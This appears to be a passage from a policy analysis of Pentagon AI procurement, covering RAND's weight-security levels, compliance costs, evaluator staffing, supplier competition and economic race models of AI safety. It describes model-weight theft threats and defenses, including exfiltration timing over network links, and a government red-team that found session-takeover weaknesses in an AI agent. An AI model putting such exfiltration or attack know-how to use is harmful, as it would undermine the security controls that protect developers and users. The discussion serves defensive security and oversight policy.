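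A rule against theft that made no exception for open-weight models would shut them out, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The research organization RAND (2024) noted that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. A sensible rule would exempt these models from the theft controls but still require checks for tampering and poisoned training data.

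This detail matters a lot to firms like Larkfield. With an open model, Larkfield can put its own copy in an approved cloud without asking a developer for permission, which removes one of the ways it could lose a classified sale. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* explains that the defense law for fiscal year 2026 bars contractors from using AI from DeepSeek, its owner High Flyer or any company based in China. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the choice has already narrowed. If the theft rules excluded American open models too, small integrators and application firms would depend entirely on the few closed developers.

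For firms new to classified work, delay would be a bigger obstacle than cost, because they can't hire a cleared workforce quickly even if they have the money. Most would have to enter through a cloud company or integrator, as Anthropic did.

### What it takes to protect model weights

"Heavy security rules" can mean anything from an annual form to an underground data center. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defined five security levels, which are now the usual way to describe this range. The definitions below follow the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

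| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically or with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The leading state hackers, on most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The leading state hackers, on most of their top-priority operations |

RAND's researchers listed the ways an attacker could steal model weights and interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, about how feasible each would be for attackers with different resources. The security levels are therefore based on structured expert judgment, and RAND reported significant disagreements among the experts. A developer that meets every item at SL3 may still fail to stop a particular gang.

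Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so large. A two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If the developer physically limits the outgoing connection to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice it. Users can still get answers through the slower connection because text is tiny compared with the model.

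In a talk, *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that brings together security staff from the labs, data center companies and government. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assumed an attacker with a thousand skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. A lab at SL5 would develop and train its models on a network with no outside connection. It would keep the weights in an enclave inside a single facility, allow only tested and signed code to run in that enclave, and move large files between sites on encrypted disks. The buildings would follow the standards for a SCIF, with shielding against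 electromagnetic leaks and interlocking doors at every entrance. Two vetted people would have to be present in the protected area at all times.

The chips are a harder problem. An SL5 lab needs AI chips that keep a model's memory inaccessible to an attacker who controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers need years to add such features. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests having hardware enforce the protection of model weights, which could allow AI to be used in sensitive settings where current chip security is too weak.

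An SL5 lab would also work more slowly. Engineers couldn't experiment interactively inside the enclave, and training one model across several sites might become infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks can stop a determined intelligence service, so the government might have to do some of the vetting. But Thiergart has also said that government clearances are too slow for AI companies, where a very high proportion of technical staff are non-citizens.

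Protecting weights also doesn't protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away a training technique in a short conversation. Protecting ideas therefore means vetting and restricting far more people than the few who have access to the weights. Section 1513 also covers development methods, so a lab might have to restrict most of its researchers if the Pentagon took that part of the law seriously.

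No public estimate seems to exist of what SL4 or SL5 would cost one company per year. In a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, contributors to the 2024 RAND report put the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Part of that money would presumably buy computing power that the developers need anyway. It is also cheaper to design security into a data center than to add it later, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

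The Pentagon may not need all of this, because it mostly uses finished models, and running a model securely is easier than training one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 sites for running trained models can be built now with proven technology. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside. Those restrictions would annoy a commercial customer but are fairly normal on a Secret network. A company with a classified cloud could probably build such a site.

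Such a site would protect the military's data and make it hard to tamper with the military's copy of the model. It would do little against theft if the developer kept another copy of the same weights at SL3, because a thief would go after the less protected copy. To prevent theft, a rule has to cover every copy, including the ones the developer uses for research and for commercial customers. The rule would then apply to the whole company instead of one military site, and complying with it would cost much more.

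### Small niches and the route through an integrator

Most application firms never hold a frontier model's weights, so SL5 would affect them only indirectly. They would still have to meet any requirements that Section 1513 adds to their own certification. Freshfields expects the AI requirements to apply deep into the supply chain, regardless of a firm's size.

The table below uses the formula to give a rough estimate of the effect of compliance costs. Each firm has fixed costs of $0.2 million a year before compliance. The middle column adds the SBA's highest estimate for CMMC Level 2, about $0.2 million a year, and the last adds the Pentagon's estimate for a small firm at Level 3, about $1.4 million a year. Level 3 stands in for a strict AI rule, since nobody knows yet what one would cost.

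| Yearly military spending on the niche | Firms without compliance costs | Firms with Level 2 costs | Firms with Level 3 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| $20 million | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| $5 million | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| $2 million | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rules cut the number of firms in each niche by roughly the same proportion, but a niche that falls from 20 firms to seven is still competitive, while one that falls from five to one is a monopoly. Much military software serves small niches, such as software that predicts failures in one type of aircraft engine.

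The table exaggerates the loss in one respect. A firm needs only one certificate no matter how many niches it serves, so a certified maker of engine software can move into helicopter parts cheaply. Strict rules would therefore favor fewer firms that each sell several products.

Other firms would avoid the cost by selling through an integrator that already has its approvals. Suppose the integrator keeps 20% of the firm's sales, an illustrative figure because such terms are rarely public. If compliance costs $0.2 million a year, a firm saves money by using the integrator when it sells less than $1 million a year. If compliance costs $1.4 million, the threshold rises to $7 million. Larkfield, with $2 million in sales, would hold its own certificate under the lighter rule and use an integrator under the stricter one.

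This would keep more products available than the table suggests, but it would change who holds the contracts. If seven of ten equal firms in a niche started selling through the same integrator, the Pentagon would have four contractors, one with 70% of sales, and the HHI by contract holder would rise from 1,000 to 5,200. Soldiers could still choose among ten tools. But the integrator could decide which tools to carry and on what terms, and a firm it dropped would have to pay for its own approvals before it could sell again.

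### Three scenarios to 2030

The table gives estimated numbers of suppliers under three possible policies. "Direct sellers" are firms that could hold their own contract in an application niche worth $20 million a year. A newcomer with a famous investor would count the same as Google, so the numbers are a poor guide to market shares.

| Layer | December 2026 | Self-assessment continues | Outside certification for AI | Mandatory protection against state theft |
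|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts for classified work | 4 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Frontier developers selling general models | 3 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Leading integrators | 5 | 5 to 8 | 4 to 7 | 2 to 4 |
| Direct sellers in a $20 million niche | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 | 3 to 7 | 1 to 3 |

**Self-assessment continues.** This is the most likely outcome, at perhaps 55%. The Pentagon would keep its security duties and trust contractors to report their own compliance, for AI as well as for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Reflection, Meta or a returning Anthropic could join the three current developers. Well-funded firms like Anduril might build their own platforms and compete with the integrators. Application firms would still have to pay for the controls, so there would be fewer of them than the ten the formula gives when compliance costs are zero.

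In this scenario, the Pentagon's budget and buying habits would matter more than security. Signs of it would include a reformed CMMC with no outside assessment for most firms and continued silence about the Section 1513 plan. Section 1533 of the same law requires the Pentagon to have a standard way to assess the AI models it uses by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). If those assessments rest mostly on developers' own documents, the Pentagon has probably settled on self-assessment.

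Congress might require some new reporting and do nothing more. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would order new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A rule aimed only at large contractors would have almost no effect on the number of suppliers.

**Outside certification for AI** has perhaps a 35% chance by 2030. The Pentagon would bring back third-party assessments and extend them to AI systems under Section 1513. The cloud companies and big developers would pass, although a shortage of assessors could make newer ones wait. The main losses would be among application firms. Three to seven would sell directly, assuming costs somewhere between CMMC Levels 2 and 3, and a large share of the rest would sell through integrators. There might be as many integrators as now, but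 they would handle more of the money.

The time it takes for security rules to reach contracts makes this scenario less likely. CMMC took almost six years to go from the fiscal year 2020 defense law into contracts. At the same pace, the AI rules would reach contracts in late 2031. They could move faster because they extend an existing scheme, but the Pentagon has suspended the part of that scheme they would need most.

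Assessors would also lack an agreed set of requirements to check. The most common security standards were not designed for training AI, and labs have had to improvise their own controls, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). For example, network inspection that works in an office may be impossible at the speeds AI chips use to exchange data. The missing standards would have to be written before an outsider could certify a lab against them.

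A proposed change to the Pentagon's contract rules that mentions model weights would be the clearest sign of this scenario. Prime contractors would probably react before the rule took effect by sending their subcontractors questionnaires about AI security. A fall in the number of first-time bidders for AI software could be another sign, particularly if the firms that didn't bid kept selling to civilian customers.

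There is about a 10% chance that by 2030 developers will have to protect their most capable models against theft by states, which would mean something like SL5. Section 1513 already calls for protection similar to that of national security systems, but a developer could meet that test and still fall well short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full SL5 standard on top of the requirements for impact level 6.

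Suppose an SL5 facility cost a developer $30 billion, spread over ten years. Adding $3 billion a year to fixed costs of $7 billion would reduce the number of firms by 16%, so three developers would become two or so. But delay could do more harm than the expense. If one developer finished its secure site a year before the others, it would be the military's only source of frontier models until then, much as Anthropic was on classified networks in 2025. This is why the range goes down to one. The cloud companies have a head start because they already run classified data centers, but some might decide that a handful of government customers isn't worth the trouble.

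If the government built a shared SL5 site, more developers could afford to take part. The government would also have to decide which developers to let in, so the number of suppliers would depend more on that decision than on developers' security budgets.

The scenario would probably need a shock, such as a proven theft of model weights by a foreign state, which would make strict rules much more likely. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked in other ways. Less dramatic signs that the scenario was becoming more likely would include Pentagon money for a pilot SL5 site and new chips that can protect a model without relying on the rest of the computer.

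In the summer of 2026, NIST also published a draft analysis of security gaps in AI data centers, with basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the draft carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The draft would become far more important if the Pentagon required contractors to follow it.

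### Reasons the forecast could be wrong

The government tends to relax rules that become burdensome, as it did when it suspended CMMC's outside assessments. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and accepted more risk to move faster. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to weigh the costs and benefits of Section 1513 the same way. The rules that would shrink the market most are therefore the least likely to last, so the third scenario gets only a 10% chance.

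CSIS expects CMMC to come back "in one form or another". Switching the rules on and off could also reduce the number of suppliers. Firms that paid early for a certificate saw its value fall in July 2026, so next time they may wait until the last moment and find too few assessors.

Officials can also keep a strict rule and waive it for the firms they want. CSIS thought CMMC's second phase might have needed many waivers to avoid disrupting purchases. A waiver requires an official who knows the firm and is willing to argue for it, so Google would probably get one more easily than Larkfield. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to update its buying process within 120 days so that it could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. That should help preserve competition among frontier developers, whatever the security rules are, but it doesn't help makers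 of maintenance software. With enough waivers, the number of developers might hold steady while the number of small direct sellers fell as much as the table suggests, or more.

The Pentagon can also shut out a firm for reasons unrelated to security, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026. That decision removed a quarter of the developers that had won prototype awards seven months earlier, while the formula predicts that $200 million in security costs would remove 2%. The Pentagon was just as free to let Reflection in. Decisions like these are the main reason the ranges for frontier developers are so wide. They affect application firms less, because senior officials rarely care who makes a particular maintenance tool.

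A more hopeful possibility is that good models become cheap enough for many more firms to build. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall after it is first demonstrated, as chips and algorithms improve. By 2030 dozens of firms might be able to build models as capable as the best of 2026, which would be good enough for reading maintenance records and much other military work. Training costs would then no longer limit this part of the market, and security costs would matter more. A $200 million security bill would hardly affect a developer spending $5 billion a year, but a developer spending $50 million could not afford it.

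## Are a few suppliers easier for the government to oversee?

With a fixed number of evaluators, the government can look more closely at three suppliers than at twelve. But it then has fewer rivals to compare each one with, and it will hesitate to punish a firm it can't replace. At present the Pentagon has a larger problem, which is that its evaluators are too few and see too little. That would be true with any number of suppliers.

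### Spreading evaluators thin

If the Pentagon had 60 people who could test AI properly, it could assign 20 to each of three suppliers, but only five to each of twelve. Some of the work has to be done separately for each supplier, such as learning how it trained its model, reading its incident records, interviewing its engineers and getting accounts on its systems. A team of five might do little more than read the documents the supplier sends.

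If each evaluator has a 5% chance of finding a particular serious fault in a year, independently of the others, a team of n evaluators has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of finding it. That is 64% for a team of 20 and 23% for a team of five. The 5% is only an illustration, but any similar figure would favor having fewer suppliers, each with a larger team of evaluators.

The gap narrows when evaluators can share work. Testing whether a model leaks controlled unclassified information (CUI) takes little more work for twelve models than for three. If 30 of the 60 evaluators build shared tests and the rest work on individual suppliers, each supplier gets the work of 40 people when there are three suppliers and about 32 when there are twelve. The chance of finding the fault is then 87% with three suppliers and 81% with twelve.

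*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a rule requiring government approval before models are released would have force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could keep up with every new model. It suggests that because there are only roughly five frontier labs, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

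CMMC shows how a large number of firms can strain an oversight scheme. According to the GAO, it had 633 certified assessors in late 2025, but only 290 could lead an assessment. ExecutiveGov put the number of contractors needing Level 2 certification at about 80,000. If all of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each lead assessor would have to finish about 92 a year, or almost two a week. If the same proportion of the 1,100 assessors in August 2026 could lead, each would still have to finish about one a week.

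The pool of assessment bodies may also have been weaker than its size suggests. In a 2025 audit, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) recommended that the Cyber AB check employment records to confirm that these bodies employed their certified staff. It also wanted the Pentagon to withdraw authorization from any body that could not show its quality control lead was certified.

These figures are good evidence that a large inspection scheme is hard to staff. They are weaker evidence about AI oversight, because a CMMC assessor checks logins and encryption and may know nothing about how a model fails. Fewer AI suppliers would also barely shorten the queue, since most of the 80,000 firms don't make AI.

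### What the inspector general found

DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) is the best evidence of what happens when nobody checks contractors' security. It found weaknesses in contractually required controls at all ten research contractors it reviewed. Five did not properly control removable storage such as flash drives, four did not enforce two-factor login or strong passwords, and four left unused accounts open. The auditors listed eight kinds of weakness and found 22 failures out of a possible 80, so a typical contractor had two or three of the eight.

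One contractor had switched off the logs and alerts for unusual network activity because the system had few users and the administrator trusted them. A form with a question about network monitoring might not have revealed this, but an auditor found it by checking the settings.

The auditors blamed the Pentagon's contracting officers, who had not verified compliance. A 2020 interim rule required such checks only for new or extended contracts. When the auditors asked for checks on older contracts, the official in charge of contracting policy objected that this would need new rules and impose a heavy burden. The auditors replied that contracting officers already had the authority to check.

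The contractors weren't especially hard to oversee once auditors examined them. Several corrected problems during the audit or soon after, although the auditors visited only by video. The one that had switched off its alerts set up new ones, began daily virus scans and closed a gap in its two-factor login. Another set its network to disable unused accounts automatically.

Audits like this are rare. The inspector general carried out five on contractors' protection of CUI between 2018 and 2023, according to the National Law Review's *DoD IG Report Provides Insight into Common Missteps When Protecting CUI* (2024). If each covered ten firms, they reached 50 of the 80,000, or one in 1,600. At that rate, halving the number of suppliers would barely change a firm's chance of being caught.

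The Pentagon's own buyers are also short of training. CMMC officials hoped that 70% of the relevant acquisition staff, about 113,000 people, would take the introductory course within a year of the program's start. The GAO reported that 267 people had finished it by September 2025, seven months after the course opened and before the program began.

### Judging suppliers by one another

The main argument for having more suppliers is that the government can compare them. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer considered a regulator that sets prices for several local monopolies without knowing how cheaply each could operate. If the regulator pays each firm its own costs, the firm gains nothing by cutting them. Shleifer proposed paying each firm according to the costs of the others.

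Suppose firm i can bring its cost per unit down to c by spending R(c), and sells q units at the price the regulator sets. The regulator sets that price, p, at the average cost of the other firms. It also pays a lump sum, T, equal to their average spending on cost reduction. The firm's profit is

(p − c) × q(p) + T − R(c)

The firm can't influence p or T, so it keeps every dollar it saves. It spends on cutting costs until another dollar of spending would save only a dollar, which is the point a fully informed regulator would choose. If the firms are identical, price also equals cost.

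Comparing suppliers also helps officials find faults. If a model misidentifies 8% of the vehicles in a set of satellite images, an official with one supplier can't tell whether the model is poor or the images are difficult. If two rival models misidentify 3% and 4% of the vehicles in the same images, the official knows the first model is at fault.

More suppliers make this comparison more reliable, but the gain from each additional supplier shrinks quickly. If each supplier's results vary randomly by the same amount, the error in comparing one with the average of its n − 1 rivals is √(1 + 1/(n − 1)) times that variation. This multiplier would be 1 if the rivals' average had no random error. The table shows the multiplier alongside the evaluator problem, assuming 60 evaluators who share no work.

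| Suppliers | Evaluators per supplier | Chance of finding a serious fault | Error in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 95% | No comparison |
| 2 | 30 | 79% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 20 | 64% | 1.22 |
| 6 | 10 | 40% | 1.10 |
| 12 | 5 | 23% | 1.04 |

The Pentagon gets most of the benefit of comparing suppliers once it has three instead of one. Increasing the number from six to twelve adds very little to that benefit and halves the attention each supplier gets.

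Comparing suppliers with one another won't reveal a fault they all share. Frontier developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods, so three models might make the same mistake, and comparing each with the average would miss it. The suppliers also have to do the same job for the comparison to work, so the government can't judge a supplier of maintenance software against one that sells missile software.

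The Pentagon could compare its suppliers' general models with outside ones by running its tests on an open-weight model or a commercial model it doesn't buy. It would therefore lose less information than one would expect from the table if the number of developers fell from three to two. Specialized military software has no comparable outside products, and compliance costs are most likely to leave a single seller when the market is small.

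### Punishing a supplier the military needs

Finding a fault helps only if the supplier expects consequences for it. The government's most severe administrative tools are suspension, which temporarily bans a firm from new federal contracts, and debarment, a ban that usually lasts up to three years. An agency can still keep its existing contracts with a banned firm, and the agency's head can approve new ones for a compelling reason.

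There seems to be no good count of how often the government bans large contractors compared with small ones. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that campaigns for tougher enforcement, looked at 43 of the government's largest contractors in *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002). They had paid about $3.4 billion in fines, settlements and restitution since 1990, but only one had been banned in that time, for five days.

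Officials may have let these firms off because they needed them, or because the firms showed they could still be trusted. Under the purchasing rules, officials may ban a firm to protect the government from it, but not to punish it. A large company can dismiss the guilty managers and show that the rest of the business is sound, but if the owner of a ten-person firm commits fraud, there may be no sound business left. The list also includes no small firms for comparison.

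The launch business is a clearer example of why rivals matter. In 2003 the Air Force suspended for 20 months three Boeing units that had obtained Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during a rocket competition. It moved about $1 billion of launches to Lockheed Martin. In 2006 the two companies merged their government launch businesses. From then until it approved SpaceX in 2015, the Air Force could not have moved its largest launches to another American firm.

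In 2024 Raytheon's parent company, RTX, agreed to pay more than $950 million over allegations that included overcharging for Patriot missile systems and bribing a Qatari official. RTX kept its contracts and accepted an independent monitor for three years. Because three sources supply 90% of the Pentagon's missiles, barring the company from government contracts would have hurt the military too.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that it will sometimes drop an important supplier, at least when other developers are ready to step in. But the dispute was over use restrictions rather than a security failure, and the military was still moving classified work off Claude in September. The difficulty of switching suppliers weakens any threat to leave.

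The evaluator and punishment arguments can be combined. What a careless supplier should expect to lose is roughly

chance of being caught × chance of punishment × size of the loss

In the table, a supplier is 2.8 times as likely to be caught when there are three suppliers as when there are twelve. If a supplier that is caught and punished loses the same amount in both cases, three are easier to keep honest than twelve, unless the Pentagon is only about a third as willing to punish one of the three. Such reluctance is plausible for missiles, where a replacement takes years. It is less plausible for general AI models while at least two other developers already have approval to run theirs on the same networks. With a single supplier, the 95% chance of finding a fault is of little use because the Pentagon has no other supplier to turn to.

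### Who tests the Pentagon's AI?

The Pentagon has no single body that tests all its AI. Section 1533 of the defense law for fiscal year 2026 requires a team led by the Chief Digital and AI Office to write a common assessment framework. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and Basumallik and colleagues. Congress set no minimum performance standards and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

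The deadline for assessing major systems is seven months after the deadline for the framework, and the testing has to fit between them. If 100 systems count as major, the Pentagon will have to assess about 14 a month.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and research systems not yet in operational use are exempt. Basumallik and colleagues pointed out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A targeting tool for 40 analysts might not need the assessment that a popular writing assistant has to pass, and Larkfield's maintenance tool probably wouldn't need it either.

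The amount of evaluation work depends more on the number of systems than on the number of suppliers. If one developer's model runs in 30 systems, evaluators have to look at 30 uses, because the law ties the depth of assessment to the risk of each use. With few suppliers, evaluators have fewer models to learn, but they still have to test what each model does in a particular job.

Congress gave a related committee on advanced AI no staff or budget of its own. The Section 1533 team may also have to borrow staff, since its members already run the Pentagon's computer networks, purchasing and research.

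Meanwhile the Pentagon has cut the independent office that checks whether major weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to about 45. Section 1507 of the same defense law bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber testing teams that support the office's work unless it first gives Congress a certification. The provision may prevent further losses, but it doesn't restore the staff already lost.

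CAISI provides some outside help. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. In 2025 a small CAISI team with early access found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. The weaknesses could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

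These agreements are voluntary. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the government has been working with AI companies on safety measures it has kept secret. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much access officials now have.

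*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Several large companies will then be looking for the same scarce experts at once. As with CMMC, each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

### Proposals to put evaluators inside AI companies

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None has become law.

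| Proposal | Who would test models | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary may block release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government must approve the model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

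The SAFE AI Act would let evaluators test models before a company used them, even internally. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. They promised civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is moving.

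Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Hashim and colleagues say the bill's requirement for approval before release would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law.

None of these proposals appears to limit the number of firms, but embedding evaluators is much easier when there are few firms. If each company needed 15 evaluators, five frontier developers would need 75 and 20 would need 300. An earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors covered only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, ArcaMax reported. A threshold like that covers few companies today, but more will cross it as the AI market grows.

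Experience with nuclear power suggests that embedded inspection can work in a larger market. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each of more than 50 plant sites, and moves them after no more than seven years so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect. But reactors change slowly and the commission has had decades to train its staff, whereas an AI evaluator might face a new model every few months.

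Close relationships between evaluators and developers are a bigger danger when there are few developers. An evaluator who has spent five years on one company's systems may see that company as the obvious next employer. Rotating evaluators among five developers would reduce this risk and let them apply what they learned at one developer to the next, but rotation isn't possible with only one.

Private verifiers could spread the work of oversight more widely. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, argued for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world results, according to Capitol Releases. The CMMC record suggests that such a market takes years to build and that someone has to oversee the verifiers.

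All three proposals focus on the companies that develop frontier models. An integrator that connects a model to targeting data, or a firm that adapts it for one Air Force base, could fall outside their scope. The Pentagon would still have to test military uses itself.

### How much of the problem is staff and access?

For frontier developers, better staffing and access for evaluators would probably improve oversight much more than having one fewer supplier. Suppose 60 evaluators are split evenly among three developers and can use the models only as ordinary customers do, and that this limited access halves each evaluator's chance of finding the fault, to 2.5%. Each team of 20 then has a 40% chance of finding it. The table shows three ways to raise that chance.

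| Change | Chance of finding the fault | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers instead of three | 53% | 13 points |
| Full access to models, records and staff | 64% | 24 points |
| Twice as many evaluators | 64% | 24 points |

Access and staff account for almost four-fifths of the three gains combined. The exact share depends on invented numbers, but about three-quarters is a reasonable guess. The share would be higher if losing a developer also made the Pentagon less willing to punish the remaining two.

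More evaluators would cost little by the Pentagon's standards. Giving each of twelve suppliers 20 evaluators would take 240 people, 180 more than in the earlier example. At $300,000 each, the additional 180 would cost $54 million a year, about 0.01% of what the Pentagon committed to contracts in fiscal year 2025. Finding them would be harder, because most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, AI companies pay far more, and evaluators of classified systems need clearances. Even with a generous budget, evaluators would therefore be scarce for a few years, which is when a short list of suppliers helps most.

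The case for a short list of suppliers is strongest for frontier models, where each developer takes a lot of effort to understand and the Pentagon can still switch between at least three. It is weaker for application software, since the Pentagon could not put a full-time team in each of hundreds of small firms, even if it halved their number. It could instead assess the most dangerous uses in depth and inspect a random sample of the rest, as tax authorities do. An integrator that sells other firms' tools might offer to do this checking, which would shorten the Pentagon's list of contractors. But the Pentagon would depend on the integrator to report faults in products it makes money selling.

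## Do firms with fewer rivals invest more in safety and security?

Evaluators catch only some faults, so safety depends heavily on what a supplier spends on it when nobody is checking. Most economic models of the race to build advanced AI predict that firms with more rivals spend less on safety. Evidence from other industries is more mixed. Firms have cut corners on safety both when they were short of money and when their customers had no other supplier.

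### Why more racers usually means more danger

Many later models build on the simple race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

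Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is large, a team gains little by taking risks.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety when μ is at least en. When μ is less than en, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams, n. A team that drops some precautions gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has, but it bears the extra risk only if it wins, which happens one time in five when there are five teams.

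The table applies the model's formulas with e = 0.5. Each cell shows the chance of disaster with two teams and then with five.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 1) | Skill matters a lot (μ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% → 60% | 0% → 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% → 72% | 2.1% → 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% → 67% | 8% → 19% |

More teams reduce the danger in only one case, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins a race among five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualified this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, because in their model revealing capabilities has some effects that raise risk and others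 that lower it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift toward speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to end up worse off, because a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the researchers see a case for limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

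*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative figures for the chance of catastrophe in a race between AI labs, which is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The comparisons are more useful than the levels, because the 75% is an assumption taken from a forecasting group's scenario, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Going from three labs to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points. Making the commercial prize depend half as much on arriving first cuts it by 26 points, and a common limit on research speed cuts it by 69.

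### Models in which more rivals help

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a single developer is safest, that two rivals can be the most reckless, and that further rivals reduce the recklessness. Each firm chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. The loosest firm sets the chance of catastrophe for everyone, but looser firms are more likely to win. In Polborn's equilibrium condition, the pressure to loosen is

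(N − 1)πα / (N(N + π))

where N is the number of firms, π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how far a small advantage decides the contest. If π is 0.5, the pressure falls by about 5% when a third firm joins two, and by 63% when there are twelve. With many firms, a slightly stronger product barely changes anyone's chance of winning.

The result holds only if π is below 1, that is, if firms fear the catastrophe more than they value the prize. When π is above 1, three firms are worse than two. It is also always an equilibrium for every firm to be completely reckless, because a firm that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. The same economist reached opposite conclusions in his two papers, largely because restraint has no direct cost in this model, while firms in the later one must divide their money between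 safety and speed.

Two firms can also restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. In the model, they always race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Restraint is harder if each firm can hide its newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other responds. The 2013 result on information was the reverse because firms in that model chose only once and could not react to each other.

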